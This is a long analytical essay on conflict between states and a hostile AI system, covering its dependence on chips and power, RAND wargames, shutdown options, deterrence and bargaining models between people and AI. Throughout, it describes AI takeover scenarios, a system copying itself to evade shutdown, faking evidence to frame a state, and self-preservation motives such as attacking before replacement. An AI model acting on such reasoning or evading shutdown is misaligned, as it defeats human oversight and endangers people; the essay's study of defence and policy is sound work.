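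| Workers needed to make and repair a thousand drones | Falls slowly, as in other industries | Falls sharply as robots take over |

Armies keep most of these numbers secret. The number of drones per operator may be the most useful, because the supply of skilled pilots now limits how many drones an army can use at once. The last row would help show whether an industrial explosion had begun.

Organisation will affect how quickly either future arrives. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that military innovations spread more slowly when they require more money and reorganisation (E-International Relations, *Technology and Military Diffusion*). Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few countries have them. FPV drones cost little, and both armies in Ukraine had them in large numbers within a few years. Good drone units are harder to copy than the drones themselves, although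 Rubicon's success shows that Russia has learned to build such units.

An AI adversary could fly its own drones, so a shortage of human pilots would not limit it, but jamming still would. A large AI system in a data centre would need a signal to reach its drones, just as a human pilot does. If the signal failed, each drone would have only the software that fitted on its own small chip. The AI adversary would also need a supply of millions of drones, while its enemy was learning how to stop them.

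### Wars that people could end

In both wars, people chose the aims and could make peace. Putin and Zelensky could agree to a ceasefire, and their armies would probably obey. Trump and his vice-president acknowledged that the war on Iran had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November elections, which gave them a reason to end it. Iran's new leader also has to consider the country's population.

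Jamming and bad data would hamper an AI adversary much as they hamper a human army. But governments stop fighting because of casualties, shortages or public anger, and an AI adversary might be indifferent to all three.

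## What an AI adversary would depend on and how states could attack it

Cutting power to an AI adversary's computers would stop it, even if it were indifferent to shortages. Software needs working computers, and the most capable AI systems run on large numbers of chips that use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat. People make, install and repair these chips. How far a state could exploit these dependencies depends on where the chips are, how many copies of the system exist, and who else an attack would harm.

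### What keeps an AI system running

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an uncontrolled AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power supply, factories and robots. He thinks it could survive in a single region with only some of these. Data centres also need cooling, spare parts and, for now, people to do nearly all the physical work.

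The loss of each would take effect at a very different speed.

| What the AI adversary loses | What happens | Roughly how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The chips stop | Seconds, or a day or more if the site has generators and fuel |
| Cooling | The chips slow down, then switch themselves off | Minutes |
| Networks | Copies keep running but can't coordinate or control distant machines | Seconds |
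| Repair workers | Faults build up until whole sections fail | Weeks to months |
| New chips | Computing capacity shrinks | Years |

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives some idea of how fast chips fail. During 54 days of training the largest model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of the 419 unexpected interruptions. On the pessimistic assumption that each of those faults ruined a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year. At that rate, an AI adversary that never got another chip would still have 83 per cent of its chips after two years.

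States fighting an AI adversary could gain an advantage over time by building more computing capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If this continued, an AI adversary that began with half the world's capacity and could not add to it would have less than 5 per cent after two years. The Allies gained on Germany and Japan in much the same way, by outproducing them. The calculation assumes that chip factories would keep expanding during the war, which is doubtful because most of the important ones are in Taiwan.

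### Where the chips and data centres are

The island is Taiwan, home of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's share of the market for chips made to other companies' designs reached a record 72.5%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its position in AI is even stronger, as it makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

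The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Many are small sites that do ordinary computing, so computing power is a better measure. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives the United States about three quarters of the world's total in May 2025 and China 15 per cent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

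A fairly small number of sites hold much of this capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), a database that uses satellite images and building permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 17.1 million of them would draw up to about 12 gigawatts, excluding cooling. That is roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a large data centre still needs power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can see.

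### Blockade, sabotage and bombardment

Armed forces have long attacked supplies like these. In 1944, Allied bombers focused on the plants that made fuel for Germany, and the country's output of aviation fuel fell by more than 90 per cent between April and September. The campaign worked partly because a few dozen plants made most of the fuel. AI chips and data centres are similarly concentrated.

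The number of sites would not be much of an obstacle to an attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, over ten times the number of sites in Epoch AI's database. But most of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, where the government could order the companies to switch it off rather than bomb it. This would work if the staff obeyed and the AI system had not locked them out.

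A blockade would be most effective against chip factories, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines they need to print the most advanced chips. Finished chips are much harder to stop, since each is worth tens of thousands of dollars and a smuggler could carry several in a suitcase.

Attacks on electricity would act faster, but their effects might not last. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022, and Ukrainian engineers have repeatedly restored much of the supply. An AI adversary would need its own engineers, or equally capable robots, to do the same.

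The greatest difficulty is that people would depend on the same power and networks as the AI system. A government that shut down a regional grid to stop the system would black out its own hospitals and water pumps, whereas Britain could blockade Germany in the First World War without cutting off its own food. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes measures that escalate with the danger. A government would start by watching the system more closely and isolating particular machines, then divide networks and deny the system computing capacity. Because a long power failure could threaten billions of lives, it would turn off power and factories only to prevent something even worse.

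He argues that governments should prepare for such a shutdown by securing food, medicines and backup power. These preparations would save lives and make leaders more willing to order the shutdown.

### Copies, allies and robots

Vox points out that current models already run across several data centres, and that an AI system could quickly copy itself to every server it had access to in order to avoid shutdown. Destroying all 86 sites in the database would still leave more than half of the world's AI capacity intact.

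Suppose, more optimistically, that states destroyed or secured 99 per cent of it. The remaining 1 per cent would be equivalent to 171,000 H100s. If one copy of the AI system needed 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, the remainder could run more than 10,000 copies. They would be a tiny force compared with the 300 million in Karnofsky's calculation, and would have to get electricity without attracting attention. But a state that wanted to eliminate the AI adversary would have to find all of them.

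Gruetzemacher distinguishes stopping an AI system's activities from eliminating it, because the system might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices that could start up again once the authorities restored power and networks. Bombing could greatly weaken an AI adversary but would be a poor way to eliminate it, much as air forces have struggled to eliminate guerrillas.

Human allies would make the search harder. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that governments in long civil wars might give AI systems more authority because they were short of officials and soldiers. Outsiders would then struggle to see what the systems were doing, work out who was responsible and intervene. They call this their most speculative argument. A government that deliberately sheltered an AI system would be a bigger problem because it could protect the servers with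 its own army and air defences.

In the long run, automated industry would matter more to an AI adversary than copies of itself or allies, because it could remove the adversary's dependence on human workers. RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on security, warns that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving AI adversaries. In late 2026 few robots could repair a power station, so an AI system that seized them could use them to attack but not to replace its human workers. An industrial explosion, in which robots rapidly build more robots and factories, would give it that workforce.

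### Why an AI adversary might need people alive

RAND studied this dependence in 2025 by asking what an AI system would need to kill every human. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

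Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI system would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The third method was to heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tons of these gases would make the earth uninhabitable, but the AI system would have to get factories to produce them without anyone stopping it.

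In every case the AI system would have to aim at human extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep working without people to maintain it. The last requirement is the most important for a war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's conclusion that today's AI infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died.

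Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system in control of the world could make people do what it wanted. It could order some of them to kill others and take as long as it liked. Historical evidence offers the reply some support, since occupying armies have usually got local workers to keep the power stations running. But the reply assumes that the AI system has already won. During a war, workers could strike, flee or damage the machines, and soldiers might be fighting to free them.

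Killing everyone is also far harder than defeating a state. An AI adversary might ruin a country while still depending on human workers elsewhere. It would have a practical reason to spare the people and power stations that kept it running, but might have no such reason to spare anyone else.

### Finding out who attacked

Before a state could attack an AI adversary's supplies, it would have to know that an AI was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested how American officials and analysts might handle this. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with different participants, who played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

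Each run lasted two hours and had two stages. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

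The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed.

- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI system had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread further.

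A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. But the participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for essential services, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

All four groups wanted to counterattack once they knew they were fighting an AI system, but they were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. One group noticed that the AI system would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed whether to encourage the public to smash dangerous machines, but could not agree.

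The exercise is modest evidence. Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former government officials among the 50 participants, and the rest were analysts. RAND also designed the first stage so that nobody could identify the attacker, so participants predictably found this uncertainty important. Their wide disagreement over how to respond is more informative. If they guessed wrong in the first week, they could have started a war with the country whose help they would need in the second week.

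Real investigators might not have an answer within a week. To trace a cyberattack to a government, they look for servers and software that its hackers have used before, and for signs of the hackers' language and working hours. A capable AI system could fake all of this evidence. It could also run on rented servers in China, and the attack would then really come from Chinese territory. Investigators of the 2026 attempt to hack the US Department of Education could say only that the agents were apparently OpenAI's, even though those agents were not known to be trying to frame anybody.

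### Three last resorts

A state might not identify the attacker until the AI system had already spread around the world. For that situation, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three options that the United States could try on its own and at short notice, and concludes that none would be reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

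Nobody could know in advance how well an electromagnetic pulse would work. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many data centres offer similar protection. The pulse would probably damage power grids more, which might stop the AI system but would also cut off electricity, communications and everything that depended on them. An AI system with backups or protected robots might recover faster than people. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer finds the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances and doubts it is viable even then.

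States could try to shut down the global internet to stop the AI system from copying itself and coordinating its copies. But the internet has no central switch. A government could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. The companies that run the internet's main networks are in many countries, and a clever AI system might find routes that the shutdown missed.

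Vermeer thinks that some of these methods might disrupt the internet for a while, but that a complete physical shutdown is infeasible. A shutdown would harm banking, emergency services, factories and armies. It also wouldn't remove the AI system from any computer, so people would have to hunt for the copies without the internet.

The third option is to use specialised AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile system needed. Another kind would search for copies of the hostile system and delete them. This second kind might have an advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the hostile system had to steal computing power. But people might not be able to control a program with enough freedom to win. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work and less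 destructive than the other two options, but highly speculative.

His conclusions apply only to a very late stage of a conflict. He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would be better than a nuclear pulse wherever a government knew its targets. Planning with other countries beforehand would also give governments more options. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency shutdowns, though researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. RAND's two studies suggest that the most useful capability would be recognising an AI attack within hours, when cutting the power at a few sites might still be enough.

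### Hardware in other countries

Most of the world's AI hardware is in the United States. If an AI adversary were running in Virginia, France could not cut its power without American help. The United States would have the same problem with copies running in China. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containing a system spread across borders would require either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

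Violating another state's sovereignty to attack an AI system could easily start an ordinary war. If American missiles hit a data centre near Shanghai, the United States would have attacked China, whatever was running on the servers. The Chinese government might not believe the American explanation, especially if the AI system had been behaving well in China. The war that followed would have borders, armies and governments on both sides, and the AI system might survive it on servers in a third country.

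States have sometimes attacked each other's dangerous technology without starting a war. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq was already at war with Iran, and Iraq did not strike back. The Stuxnet computer virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But in both cases the target was much weaker than the attacker or its allies. Iraq also responded to the bombing with a larger, secret weapons programme.

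*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on such attacks. It argues that a state close to building a superintelligent AI system would endanger its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. The rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and hacking, then attack power stations or the data centres themselves. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommends building data centres away from cities so that attacks on the centres would kill fewer people.

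The theory is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A government can tell when a nuclear missile has landed, but it may not know when a rival's AI research has become dangerous, so it could attack too late or attack a harmless project. If the rival had copies of its software elsewhere, an attack might only delay the work. A country that lost an important data centre might also respond with missiles. The theory depends on both sides treating sabotage as a limited act, which they have not agreed to do.

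States could instead agree on the rules first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that many recent models exceed, and monitor smaller training runs down to 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would first respond to a country that broke the rules with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, but could disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. The treaty would permit strikes as a last resort.

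An agreement like this would make an American strike less likely to cause a war with China, because the two governments would have accepted the same rules. The danger of war would remain if the forbidden project were in another nuclear-armed country, particularly one that had not signed. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

Both proposals are meant to stop dangerous AI systems from being built, so a strike under either would be an attack on a human government's project. They would be less useful against an existing AI adversary, which would need chips to run on but might not need another large training run. The treaty's records of chip locations could still help states find the adversary.

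### Whether threats would work

States also threaten destruction in the hope of never having to carry it out. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that this would work on an uncontrolled AI system, which would have different motives from people and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Governments deter each other by threatening cities, armies and leaders' lives. An AI adversary might have no cities and might not mind losing a copy of itself if others survived.

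The AI would also have to expect the victim to identify it as the attacker. If it could make its attack look like China's, it would have little reason to fear punishment.

An AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to protect its chips, even if it had no fear of death, because it would need them to pursue that goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence. If the chips were vulnerable, a state could gain leverage over the system by threatening them. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* treats kill switches as a source of leverage over an escaped system.

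I think the reply is right but incomplete. The AI system must have something to lose, and it must also expect to keep it by staying peaceful. Suppose it values victory at 100 and its own destruction at 0, and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of success and otherwise ends in its destruction. Attacking is then worth 10, so the system would do better to stay peaceful if it valued peace at more than 10. But if its developers planned to replace it next month with a model that had different goals, peace might be worth almost nothing to it. Even an attack with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success would then be worth trying, and threatening to destroy the system would make no difference.

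States could also try to deter an AI adversary by making its attacks likely to fail. In the example, cutting the chance of success from one in ten to one in fifty would reduce the value of attacking from 10 to 2. States could do this without knowing what the AI system cares about or tracing an attack afterwards. Gruetzemacher argues that well-protected infrastructure and believable plans for a shutdown would make a takeover harder to plan and so discourage one. Backup power and food stocks would make the shutdown more believable, because without them an AI system might doubt that a government would cut off its own hospitals.

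Even then, a system that expected people to shut it down anyway would have little to lose by attacking. To deter it, a state would have to combine the threat with a promise to leave the system running if it did not attack, and the system would have to believe it.

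## Whether a state and an AI system could settle without fighting

If the system believed that promise, it would have struck a bargain with the state. States settle most of their disputes by bargaining, and political scientists have studied why bargaining sometimes fails. In a 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, Goldstein uses their work to argue that bargains between people and AI systems would be unusually likely to fail.

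### Why a better deal than war usually exists

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, whoever wins. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that this makes wars hard to explain. If two governments knew how a war would end, they could agree to that result beforehand and avoid the losses. If they didn't know, they could still divide what was in dispute according to each side's chances of winning. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why a government that expected to gain by attacking couldn't do better by negotiating.

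Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than a fight. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) sets out the version of the bargaining model that Goldstein applies to AI. Suppose a state and an AI system both want a pot of resources worth 1. The AI system would win a war with probability p, the war would destroy a share d of the pot, and the winner would take the rest.

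- Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI system, so it would refuse any smaller share.
- Fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to the state, so the state would leave the AI system at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The gap between these limits is always d, the share a war would destroy. If the AI system had an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the AI system would accept 0.4 or more and the state would offer up to 0.6. If the AI system's chance were 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92, so the state would keep between 0.08 and 0.28 despite being much weaker. (Goldstein's paper leaves out the first "1 −" in the upper limit, evidently by mistake.)

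The calculation assumes that there is some true chance of victory, that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over, and that neither side enjoys gambling. The two sides don't have to like each other or share values. Fearon thinks they can nearly always divide the stakes, because they can add money or other concessions. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Electricity and computing time would be even easier to divide.

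The assumption that neither side prefers to gamble is less safe for an AI system. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred a 50% chance of getting everything to a guarantee of half, though he thinks Hitler may have. Nobody knows how common that preference would be among AI systems. A system that needed to control nearly all the world's chips to reach its goal might see little value in half of them.

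### Disagreement about who would win

The range of deals can disappear if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the AI system puts its chance of winning at a, and the state puts the AI system's chance at b. The AI system demands at least a(1 − d), and the state offers at most 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d). No deal is acceptable to both when (a − b)(1 − d) is greater than d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, they won't settle if the AI system's estimate of its own chance of winning is more than 0.25 above the state's estimate of that chance. For example, an AI system that put its chance at 0.7 would demand at least 56% of the total, but a state that put the AI system's chance at 0.4 would offer no more than 52%.

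A deal can survive more disagreement if both sides expect a more destructive war.

| Share of the pot that a war would destroy | Largest gap between estimates that still allows a deal |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.05 |
| 10 per cent | 0.11 |
| 20 per cent | 0.25 |
| One third | 0.50 |
| One half | 1.00 |

If both sides expected fighting to lose them half the value of what was at stake, no disagreement about who would win could rule out a deal, because two estimates of the same probability can't differ by more than 1. War is more likely to start by misjudgment when the expected losses are small. For example, a government that thought it could beat an AI system by switching off a few data centres might see little reason to compromise.

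The two sides could try to compare their evidence, but Fearon explains that they often wouldn't, because each would get a better deal by appearing stronger than it was. Neither would then have much reason to believe the other. To prove its strength, an honest side might also have to reveal its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia underestimated Japan's army. Japan couldn't correct this just by saying its troops were good, and explaining how it intended to win would have made winning harder.

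An AI system would have the same difficulty. It could prove that it could break into a power company's network by breaking in, but engineers would then fix the flaw it had used. A state that described its plans for an emergency shutdown would help the AI system prepare for one.

A mediator might not solve this problem either. *Causes of War*, a survey of economic research (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), explains that a strong side will fight unless it gets a large share of what is in dispute. If a mediator gave a large share to anyone who claimed to be strong, weak sides would make the same claim. The only way to discourage false claims is to attach some risk of war to claiming strength. So as long as each side's strength is hidden, no way of negotiating can guarantee peace. If both sides know the balance of strength and are unsure only how much the other minds losing people or equipment, they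 can divide what is in dispute in proportion to strength, and both will prefer that to war. This suggests that governments have more to gain from measuring what AI systems can do than from finding out how much the systems mind losses.

Goldstein expects people to be very bad at estimating an AI system's chances of winning a war. Tests of AI systems produce scores, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but nobody knows how to turn a score into a probability of winning. People also have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Some weapons would work differently against an AI system. Nerve gas, for example, doesn't harm a server. Developers can't read a system's plans from its inner workings, and AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in new situations.

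Goldstein recognises that two sides that knew equally little might make the same bad estimate, with both guessing 50 per cent. But he thinks AI systems and people might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that bluffs would be more effective when nobody had a reliable starting point. He also expects people to be overconfident. Some officials might not believe that software could fight a war at all, and would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

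Overconfidence seems the most serious of these. Officials who judged AI by how GPT-5.6 Sol did on the AI Security Institute's hardest network would have badly underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when the other side stands firm in a crisis, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. He suggests that ordinary misjudgement may cause more wars than secrets about military strength. If so, even honest warnings from an AI system might not help.

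### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree exactly on their chances of winning can still go to war if those chances are about to change. Suppose a state and an AI system will divide a pot of 1 this year and another pot of 1 next year, and care equally about both years. The state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war this year but would have only a 0.2 chance next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both pots, and the winner would keep the rest.

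- If the state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28.
- If it waits, it can get at most the whole pot this year, which is 1. Next year the stronger AI system need offer it only what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total is 1.16.

The state does better by attacking, although a deal could leave both sides better off than a war would. The AI system can expect only 0.32 from a war this year, so it would willingly give up all of this year's pot and promise the state 0.3 of next year's. That would give the state 1.30 and the AI system 0.70. But next year the AI system could offer 0.16 instead, and the state would have to accept. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because one side can't be trusted to keep a deal that would benefit both.

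The figure of 1.16 is based on the assumption that the AI system could dictate terms once it was stronger. If the state could instead hold out for the best terms the AI system would accept without fighting, it would get 0.36 next year and 1.36 in total, so it would wait. A court or an alliance that improved the weaker side's bargaining position in later talks could therefore prevent a war even if it did not change who would win.

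Powell considers a similar case in which a new pot arrives every year, forever. One year's concession then matters very little, so a smaller shift in power is enough to cause a war. If both sides are patient, the state will attack when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is greater than d, the share of the pot that a war would destroy. If that share is a fifth, a sudden fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough, compared with more than 45 points in the two-year example.

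Fearon's declining state goes to war because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. A government might therefore attack an AI system that didn't intend to use force, only because the system would soon be able to get its way without force.

Germany feared something similar in 1914, when Russia's army was growing stronger. Russia could have promised not to push too hard against Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, in the Balkans, but nobody could have made a stronger Russia keep the promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

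The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. His claim covers only wars that happened, so it can't be used to estimate how often power shifts lead to war. For example, the United States overtook Britain economically in the same period without the two going to war.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power towards AI. Developers keep training AI systems with more data and computation, which has improved them fairly predictably. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and a sudden jump leaves less time to negotiate or find allies. AI systems can also help design better AI systems, so progress might speed up.

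Power could also shift toward the state. An AI adversary that couldn't get new chips would fall behind states that kept building data centres, and might attack early for the same reason as the declining state in the example. A system that expected its developers to replace it soon would have even less time to act. One therefore can't tell from the model which side would strike first without also knowing who controls the chip factories.

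### Off-switches and self-improvement

Some deals would themselves shift power between the two sides. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon thinks both sides would clearly have preferred to avoid that war.

Goldstein expects the main disputes between people and AI systems to be of this kind. An AI system with almost any goal would want to improve itself, which would make it harder to defeat. People would want a reliable off-switch, but an AI system that accepted one would give up most of its ability to resist. If its chance of winning a war fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the least it could expect in later bargaining would fall from 0.4 to 0.08. The state could promise it more, but the AI system could not enforce the promise.

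Baliga and Sjöström call a related problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so encouraged them to come back for more. In one of their examples, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and a rival's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the resources. Suppose the resource is computing capacity and an AI system starts with a tenth of it. Its chance of winning is 0.54, so a war is worth 0.44 to it after subtracting the loss from fighting, which is more than the 0.1 it has.

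The state could offer the AI system more chips, but each extra chip would also make the AI system more dangerous. With a share of 0.6, the AI system would have a 0.74 chance of winning and a war would be worth 0.64 to it, so it would still want to attack. It would be satisfied only with at least two thirds, and the state would rather fight than give up more than 0.64. They therefore go to war, although any share between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been better for both if the AI system could have promised to stop there.

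Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a small improvement would make the AI system a little stronger. This seems too pessimistic. In Powell's model, a small enough shift in power doesn't make war inevitable. Fearon later showed that two sides can avoid war even over a resource that makes its owner stronger, if they can hand it over in pieces that each change the balance of power only slightly. A state might let an AI system add a little computing capacity each year and inspect the system before allowing more.

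Such an arrangement would depend on good measurement, since a small increase in computing capacity could produce a sudden jump in ability. Off-switches would be harder to divide up. A switch could cover only half of a system's data centres, but control of the last one would be worth far more to the system than control of the first, because the system could recover as long as one working copy remained.

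The stronger side could also limit itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength to stop its rivals from attacking. European powers sometimes compensated each other in this way when one of them gained territory. An AI system might likewise accept a cap on its chips. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems, though the second rule would be hard to enforce while developers gained so much by breaking it.

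### Civil wars and AI states

The model has two sides, each of which can make decisions and hold its members to them. AI systems might have no government that could do this. If several thousand systems were fighting and one signed a ceasefire, the rest could continue.

Goldstein describes how AI systems could gradually form a government, starting with strikes and moving on to shared funds, mutual protection and finally taxation. A state could negotiate with that government, but the government would also be a more dangerous opponent. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't organise a rush. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it hard to act together, or giving them some rights within existing countries so that they feel loyal to those countries.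 If war broke out anyway, divided AI systems would be easier to defeat but harder to make peace with.

The conflict could then be a civil war inside one or more countries, and civil wars tend to last longer than wars between states. Powell reports that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ.

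Part of the reason is that states can keep their armies after a peace treaty, whereas rebels usually have to disarm and then trust the government they were fighting. Disarming itself shifts power to that government. For AI rebels, it would probably mean handing over their servers or accepting an off-switch, which are the terms they would have most reason to refuse.

A country could instead let the AI systems form a state of their own. Goldstein suggests that people could do this voluntarily before any war, possibly in Antarctica. He hopes that a democratic AI state would rarely fight human democracies, since democracies have almost never fought one another. But that record comes entirely from human voters, who fund wars with their taxes and risk their children's lives, and AI voters might do neither. An AI state could also keep its own forces, which would avoid the problem of disarmament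 but leave its neighbours worried about how fast it was growing.

Goldstein thinks an AI revolution would be most likely to succeed in a weak state, and he suggests that other countries could promise in advance to intervene against one there. But a government that knew help was coming might be less willing to compromise with its AI systems, so the promise could make a revolution less likely to succeed without making it less likely to start.

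Human politics could also prevent a settlement. Goldstein warns that leaders might blame AI systems for unemployment and start a war to distract voters. Fearon leaves such motives out of his model because he wants to explain why even sensible governments fight. A leader who stood to win an election by attacking might turn down a deal that was better for the country than war.

### Whether a stronger system would compromise

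In April 2024, philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* set off an online debate about whether AI systems would fight people at all. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that makes AI training environments, argued that AI systems would usually compromise. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital currency design, disagreed.

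Barnett's main point in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* is that peace doesn't depend on shared values. Economists routinely assume that strangers, companies and countries care only about themselves, yet their models don't usually predict war. War costs more and is riskier than trade for anyone who can negotiate and has reasonably good information. He thinks this should apply to AI systems too, whatever their goals and however strong they are. He expects AI systems with goals unlike ours to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and buy what they want.

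Dai replied, in the discussion of Dung's paper, that economists still don't agree on what causes wars, and that many small changes to the simple model lead to war. He imagined AI systems that put their chance of winning at 99 per cent while people put their own at 50 per cent. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, the AI side would demand at least 79 per cent of them and people at least 40 per cent, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. They could reach a deal only if both expected a war to destroy about a third of the resources or more.

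He also asked how people could know that AI systems wouldn't take everything later, when they were stronger, since even a clever guarantee might be a trick. He expected people to end up consuming much more than they produced, and pointed out that societies have often robbed or killed groups that did this, as communist governments did to landlords.

Barnett answered that people are already irrational and most of them still live in peace, so he saw no reason why making one side more rational should cause more wars. Dai replied that people have seen many human wars and can judge their chances in them fairly well, but have never seen a war with AI. Barnett accepted that the chance of such a war might be more than 10 per cent, although he didn't think it was the default.

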